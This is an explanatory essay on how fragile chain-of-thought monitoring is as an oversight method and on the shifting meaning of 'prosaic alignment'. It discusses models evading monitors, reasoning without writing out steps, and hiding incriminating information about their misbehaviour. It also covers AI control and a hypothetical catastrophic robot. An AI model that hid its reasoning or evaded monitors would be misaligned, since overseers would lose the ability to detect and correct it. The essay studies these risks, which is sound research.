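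Many researchers used to dismiss monitoring a model's written reasoning because models often give reasons that aren't the real ones. Shah and Farquhar reply that this happens mostly on easy tasks, where the model could have answered without writing anything. On a hard task, the model needs to write out its reasoning to succeed. Their team tested this and found that models struggled to evade monitors when a task required written reasoning. This is a good answer for now, but it means the method gets weaker as models find more tasks easy.

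### How small a change could end it

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) called readable reasoning a "new and fragile" opportunity. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped write the paper. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan argued similarly in *The case for reasoning transparency*, a 2026 essay for the DeepMind Institute, a platform started by Google researchers. They described the chain of thought as a window through which developers can watch for scheming and deception, and wrote that developers must strive to keep it open.

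Ordinary progress in pretraining may be enough to close it. Jeffrey Wang and colleagues studied the causes in OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). One of their main measures was perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability *pᵢ* to the token that actually comes next at position *i*, then over *n* tokens

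perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ*ᵢ* ln *pᵢ*).

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Wang and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity were also better at reasoning without writing out their steps. Pretraining trains models to predict text better, so the most routine way of improving a model also makes this problem worse. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collected further evidence of the link and asked every leading developer to publish its own figures, as OpenAI had.

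Reasoning written in ordinary language could also become less reliable. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling what their reasoning showed, and that further training after pretraining made them worse at it. This was reassuring, because a model that can't control its reasoning probably can't hide much in it. But in November, Wang and colleagues found that RL and training on model-generated data can increase this control. They call both their measures imperfect proxies, since a model that could reason silently may still write everything down, but they still expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

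Architecture matters too. In September 2026 *The Information* reported that GPT-6 Astra uses "recurrent depth", meaning it runs some of its layers more than once before it chooses a token. A 100-layer network that runs every layer twice can do 200 hidden steps in a row. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, said that if the report was true, it might be the worst development for AI safety so far. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, didn't deny the report but replied that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. According to *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026), both men had signed the 2025 paper on the fragile opportunity, which included a request that developers report changes like this.

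Pachocki's figure is some reassurance, because a model with twice GPT-4's depth still can't do thousands of steps without writing them out. But depth measures only the number of hidden steps, and the perplexity results suggest that better models get more done in each one. OpenAI's tests found that Astra's reasoning contained less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did, according to the safety documentation quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. These tests can't show how much of the decline came from the architecture. The trend also extends beyond Astra. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tested leading models for the British institute and found that many of the properties that make them easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

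None of these changes looks like a fundamental insight. Lower perplexity continues an existing trend, and running layers repeatedly brings back some of the recurrence that the transformer removed in 2017. A more extreme design would let the model pass its internal numbers from one step to the next without turning them into words. Hidden computation could then grow with the length of the task, as it did in the recurrent networks of the 1990s. This design would count as new only under the safety-relevance test, since an informed person in 2016 could easily have described it and it would still learn by gradient descent.

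### Repairs and replacements

Developers may be able to train models to keep their reasoning informative. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for how much it reveals about the model's output. For a given prompt, the amount is the average of

ln [*p*(output | reasoning) / *p*(output)].

If a model is equally likely to give any of four outputs, its reasoning scores ln 4 ≈ 1.39 when it makes clear which one is coming, and 0 when it fits all four equally well. The researchers tried this on three models whose reasoning had become less informative in different ways, and monitoring improved for all three.

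This is encouraging, but a model's written reasoning can predict what it will do without revealing why. The accompanying paper, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), also accepts that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't learn to hide things selectively. The technique acts on what the model writes, so it doesn't restore the limit on hidden computation that made the model need to write out its reasoning.

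If researchers can no longer read a model's reasoning, Shah and Farquhar expect to rely next on AI control, which treats the model as an untrusted insider. Their colleagues are also preparing to use probes and other tools for examining the network's internals. These methods should keep working through more changes because a wider range of systems meets their requirements, but UK AISI judges that other methods can't yet fully replace readable reasoning.

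DeepMind's team has also begun to check new designs for this problem directly. It applied its transparency measures to DiffusionGemma, a model that drafts a whole passage and refines it repeatedly instead of writing one token after another. Checks like this are more useful to safety researchers than deciding whether a design is a new paradigm. A deep discovery about why people learn from so few examples might lead to better language models that still write out their reasoning, and most current safety methods would carry over. Running a model through the same layers a few more times is a much smaller idea, but it could do far more damage to oversight. Even if Christiano is right that AGI needs no fundamentally new idea, safety researchers could lose one of their best methods before AGI arrives.

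## How did "prosaic alignment" come to name a style of research?

Researchers often use the label "prosaic alignment" for methods like these, which they develop and test on current language models. In 2016 it referred to the problem of aligning an AGI built from known techniques. Much of the early work on that problem was theoretical. Christiano used only algebra to bound how much is lost by not knowing an AGI's design, and the case for debate relied heavily on complexity theory.

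*Tabooing 'Agent' for Prosaic Alignment*, a forum post from 2019, is a good example of the older usage, and it contains no experiments at all. It describes prosaic AGI development as using a lot of "dumb" computation to get around our ignorance of how intelligence works. It then simplifies training to drawing models at random until one passes a test. For any model that passes,

P(model | pass) = P(model) / P(pass),

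and a model that fails drops out. Suppose that 2% of the possible models always behave as intended, 1% pass the test but do something catastrophic elsewhere, and 97% fail. The developer then has a one in three chance of ending up with a catastrophic model, and running the same test again doesn't improve the odds. The post imagines a robot that clears rubbish perfectly in simulations. In a real dump it does so by building self-copying nanobots, which go on to eat the Earth. Prosaic alignment, as the post defines it, is the project of preventing failures like this one.

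By November 2021, the term's meaning had begun to change. In a LessWrong discussion of Yudkowsky's views, one commenter wrote that if superintelligence never arrives, "prosaic alignment is the only kind of alignment". Someone objected that this didn't follow from the original definition. Christiano expected current techniques to produce very capable AI, so "prosaic" was "never meant to imply 'dumb'".

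Another participant in the discussion explained whom he counted as prosaic alignment researchers mostly by listing where they worked, including OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The person he was arguing with guessed that at least a quarter of the people at those places hadn't read the "sequences", Yudkowsky's long series of essays on rationality. Both were describing a community more than a view about how AGI would be built.

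At the end of 2024 a LessWrong author announced a move from "mechanistic" to "prosaic" interpretability. Both kinds study neural networks, so "prosaic" here must refer to the method. In 2026 Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, used the word for a property of models. Commenting on Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026), he contrasted "deep" problems of alignment with today's "prosaic" ones, and thought that progress on the deep problems would probably make models "more prosaically aligned" too, which roughly means better behaved in everyday use.

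### Why the meaning changed

Nobody decided to change the term's meaning, so any account of why it changed is partly guesswork. AISafety.info explains the most important link between the original assumption and the style of research. If AGI will use the techniques we already have, researchers can test their proposals on existing systems, so the work is "often relatively concrete and empirical". People gradually came to use "prosaic alignment" to mean this experimental work rather than the assumption that led to it.

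This could happen only once there were systems worth experimenting on. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a language model strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values. Two years later, Anthropic's first paper noted that researchers used to have a good excuse for not working on alignment directly, because no general-purpose, highly capable AI was available. Language models removed that excuse, since a researcher could use one to test in an afternoon an idea that would have had to be tested on a toy substitute in 2018.

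The meaning of "alignment" was changing at the same time. OpenAI applied the word to existing models in its 2021 paper on Codex, a model that writes code, and again in January 2022 when it released InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with human feedback. Some safety researchers complained because they had reserved the word for an unsolved problem.

Researchers also stopped having to defend the assumption. Christiano had to argue in 2016 that prosaic AGI was worth planning for. Richard Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, wrote in August 2026 that events had vindicated the idea, since AGI is much closer and nobody has learned anything fundamentally new about intelligence. Plenty of researchers still disagree. But when most of the field assumes that AGI will be prosaic, the word can only distinguish safety researchers from each other if it refers to something else, such as how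 they work.

Critics made "prosaic alignment" the name of a style of research. They thought that most experiments on language models missed the point, and they needed a name for what they opposed. "Prosaic", which ordinarily means commonplace or unimaginative, was already used for the researchers they had in mind.

The phrase's ambiguous grammar made this change in meaning easier. Ngo calls "prosaic AI alignment" an "extremely poor choice of terminology" because Christiano seems to have meant "[prosaic AI] alignment", but readers can just as easily take it as "prosaic [AI alignment]". A few months earlier, a commenter in the thread that proposed date-stamping the word had bracketed the phrase the way Christiano seems to have meant it.

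### Assumption and method are separate choices

Whether someone expects AGI to be prosaic doesn't determine whether she works with equations or with experiments. All four combinations exist.

| | Assumes that AGI will be prosaic | Doubts it, or needs no view |
|---|---|---|
| **Theory** | *Tabooing 'Agent' for Prosaic Alignment* | Steven Byrnes's work on AGI that learns as a brain does |
| **Experiments on existing models** | Google DeepMind's tests of whether models can evade monitors | Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot trained on human judgements |

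Much of Christiano's later work belongs in the theory row, so it isn't prosaic alignment in the newer usage, even though he introduced the term "prosaic AGI". *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a 2023 essay, described his research at the time as an attempt to solve alignment with mathematics, and was sceptical of it because progress in deep learning has come from experiments.

Sparrow is an imperfect example of alignment work on current systems by people who don't believe known techniques will lead to AGI. According to Ngo, Demis Hassabis thought that language was of limited value to a system with no contact with the physical world. His company, DeepMind, trained Sparrow anyway and described it in a paper about improving the "alignment of dialogue agents". He later admitted he had expected the method to fail because it "seemed too easy". But Hassabis doubted language models rather than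 known techniques in general, and DeepMind's preferred alternative, agents that learn in virtual worlds, was very close to Christiano's 2016 recipe. A clearer example is an engineer who may have no opinion about AGI but has to stop a text-adventure game from producing pornography, as some at OpenAI did in the early days of its language models.

MIRI objected that aligning an AGI takes a much deeper understanding of intelligence, and Christiano treated this as an objection to working on prosaic AGI. Ngo thinks Christiano's framework left out the possibility that developers could build an AGI without that understanding and later use the understanding to align it. Engineers built steam engines long before anyone had a theory of heat, and the theory still applied to those engines. Ngo now favours using agent foundations, the mathematical study of what goals, beliefs and agents are, to align neural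 networks that developers build by ordinary means.

He admits that this creates an awkward case for the definition, since developers apply alignment techniques throughout training rather than after it. If one of those techniques depends on a profound new theory, it isn't obvious that the resulting AGI is prosaic. One could reasonably call it prosaic if the developers could have built an equally capable but unaligned system without the theory.

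### An argument that needs both meanings

The two senses do real damage when an argument starts with one and finishes with the other:

1. AGI will be prosaic.
2. So the alignment we need is prosaic alignment.
3. Prosaic alignment consists of experiments on today's models.
4. So experiments on today's models will be enough.

Step 2 is true if "prosaic alignment" means aligning a prosaic AGI, and step 3 is true if the term means the style of research. No single meaning makes both true, so the conclusion doesn't follow, even if one is certain that AGI will be prosaic.

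To be valid, the argument also needs the premise that whatever aligns today's models will align much more capable ones built in the same way. Hubinger, MIRI and their critics disagree about this premise, and the word "prosaic" can't settle it. Developers built GPT-2 and the models of 2026 with many of the same techniques, but nobody could have used GPT-2 to test a method for detecting hidden plans, because GPT-2 had no plans.

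A participant in the 2021 discussion argued more carefully that if superintelligence turns out to be roughly "multimodal GPT-17 plus reinforcement learning", it is exceptionally important to understand how models of GPT-3's size work. He assumed only the hypothesis about AGI and concluded that the experiments are important, without claiming that they will be enough.

*Alignment is proven tractable* (2026) goes further, claiming that people can now convey to a computer what their words mean and what they actually prefer, which they couldn't do ten years ago. That fairly describes current models, and it is progress on a problem that looked very hard in 2016. But "proven" is too strong, because a system can understand perfectly what people want without trying to bring it about.

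Sceptics can make the same mistake in the opposite direction. Someone who thinks experiments on chatbots are shallow may conclude that "prosaic alignment" is hopeless, and then that nobody can align an AGI built from known techniques. Ngo's combination of a prosaic AGI with a new theory shows why that doesn't follow either.

### Wentworth's complaint

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, made the best-known attack on the style in December 2024. *The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024) compares most safety researchers to the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. Wentworth takes it as given that they are looking in the wrong place, linking to earlier arguments rather than making the case himself, and asks how this happened.

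Wentworth's main explanation is selection. In his example, Alice works on a hard problem, correctly sees after a few months that she is getting nowhere, and moves into policy. Bob works on debate, produces some small results, and keeps his funding. Suppose 50 people start on each kind of problem, and each year 80% of those on the hard one leave but only 20% of those on the easy one do. After two years, 2 people are left on the hard problem and 32 on the easy one. This model could explain why the field looks as it does, but it gives the same result whether or not the easy problem matters, so it doesn't show that the field is wrong. Wentworth acknowledges that the easy work could be the right work.

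In the comments he proposed that researchers test a piece of work by asking whether it will still be relevant once someone has solved the rest of the problem, given that several other things will have to change in unpredictable ways first. He thought that prosaic alignment, as a category, failed this test.

Leo Gao, a safety researcher at OpenAI, agreed that most of it was probably poor but disagreed that all of it was. He compared Wentworth to the linguists who insisted for years that neural networks had made no progress on "real" language understanding. He wrote that at least 90% of the papers at a big machine-learning conference are useless for AGI, yet the field still advanced alarmingly fast. When GPT-2 came out, nobody could tell whether its story about unicorns was a first step towards AGI or a passing amusement.

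The analogy is a good reply to anyone who infers from many bad papers that there are no good ones, but it is a weaker reason for optimism. Researchers who scaled up language models could watch the prediction error fall, while safety researchers have no comparable measure of progress.

Gao's first counterexample was interpretability. Wentworth mostly accepted it, and said that with about ten times as long as he expected to have, the field might well solve the core problems. But he didn't count interpretability as prosaic alignment, because it was "quite different in terms of culture and mindset". Gao didn't mind what people called it, and offered four more:

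- building small models that show a feared failure, such as deception, with as little prompting as possible
- the science of generalisation, which asks why networks sometimes carry what they learn over to new situations and sometimes don't
- reward models that stay accurate when a system tries hard to exploit them
- scalable oversight, including experiments that use people in place of untrustworthy AIs.

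Wentworth called all four "basically useless in practice" for aligning an AGI much smarter than people, though he thought demonstrations of frightening behaviour might help politically. Within the science of generalisation, he made an exception for singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how networks learn, which he thought was heading in a useful direction.

These concessions weaken his case. If promising work is excluded from prosaic alignment because its culture is different, the claim that prosaic alignment makes no progress on the hard problems becomes hard to refute, since any work that did make progress could be excluded too. One commenter who shared Wentworth's worries objected that critics kept repeating the same high-level point without engaging with the details of the research, although the people doing it were often willing to change direction when someone explained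 how it might fail. Wentworth replied that he expected such engagement to lead almost nobody to do anything useful.

His test is still good if researchers apply it to each method separately. Learning from human feedback passed a version of it by working first on Atari games and later on language models, while reading a model's written reasoning may soon fail it. Both methods count as prosaic, so the label doesn't help predict which methods will last.

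When LessWrong users later reviewed the posts of 2024, one of them gave Wentworth's a negative score. The reviewer took most of it to be a complaint from someone who prefers "physics-type approaches" to "prosaic ones", and thought that much of what Wentworth called streetlighting was a sensible preference for problems that people can solve. The disagreement was about taste in research and no longer involved the hypothesis about how AGI will be built.

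### Ngo's alternative

A few months before Wentworth's post, *Defining alignment research* (Ngo, 2024) proposed a way to sort research without the word "prosaic". Ngo first rejected sorting it by its effects, because one technique can have several effects and researchers disagree about which are good. For example, human feedback makes a model both more obedient and more capable, and a method that finds errors in a model's answers can also clean up the training data for the next model.

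He suggested asking instead what the research looks at. One question is whether it aims to improve a model's average performance or to prevent its worst behaviour, which may be rare and may appear only when the model expects nobody to notice. The other is whether it tries to make something work, to describe behaviour, or to understand the thinking that produces the behaviour. Here he borrowed from the history of psychology. B. F. Skinner and other behaviourists studied only what animals and people did, and their approach lost ground when it couldn't explain such things as how speakers produce sentences they have never heard. Ngo put some familiar kinds of work into a grid:

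| | Average case | In between | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Engineering** | Scaling | Human feedback | Resistance to deliberate attacks |
| **Science of behaviour** | Study of optimisers | Scalable oversight | AI control |
| **Science of cognition** | Interpretability based on human concepts | Mechanistic interpretability | Agent foundations |

In his proposal, work near the bottom right is alignment research and work near the top left is capabilities research. This handles interpretability better than Wentworth's appeal to culture does, because it gives a reason to separate interpretability from human feedback, which is that interpretability researchers look inside the model. It also puts mechanistic interpretability, which involves many experiments, next to the mostly mathematical field of agent foundations.

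The grid has weaknesses. Ngo says the placements are subjective, and a method's position doesn't show whether it works. One reviewer wanted to add further questions, such as whether the research makes precise claims and whether it helps explain the human side of alignment as well as the machine side. The same reviewer thought Ngo put too much weight on understanding deep learning, which "might not be The Way". The grid doesn't cover that concern because it has no place for assumptions about how AGI will be built. Researchers would still have to state those separately, which is an advantage if the aim is to stop confusing them with a style of research.

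By August 2026 Ngo had given up on "alignment research" as a rallying cry, because companies had used the name for so much work that made their models more capable. He now wants safety researchers to aim for deep scientific understanding. Marks agreed that alignment work is hard to separate from capabilities work, but thought Ngo was wrong about what good science looks like. If researchers skip simple methods like human feedback and go straight to debate, he argued, they can't tell whether a good result came from the debate or just from the human judgements that went into it. This is a strong reason to experiment with simple methods, even for those who think researchers shouldn't stop there.

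### Clearer wording

Writers can avoid nearly all of this confusion by not using "prosaic alignment" on its own. "Aligning prosaic AGI" names the problem that Christiano posed, and "experiments on current models" names the research style. A method that needs no new theory is an "existing alignment technique". Whether a method needs new theory is separate from the research style, since people can discover new theories by experiment and analyse old techniques with mathematics.

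"Prosaic alignment is going well" could mean that current models behave better than last year's, that experiments are producing results, or that researchers are closer to aligning an AGI built from known techniques. Hubinger roughly accepts the first two claims and rejects the third. A writer who has to specify one of these claims also has to decide which of them the evidence supports. Critics, too, would do better to name the method they doubt and the change they expect to break it.
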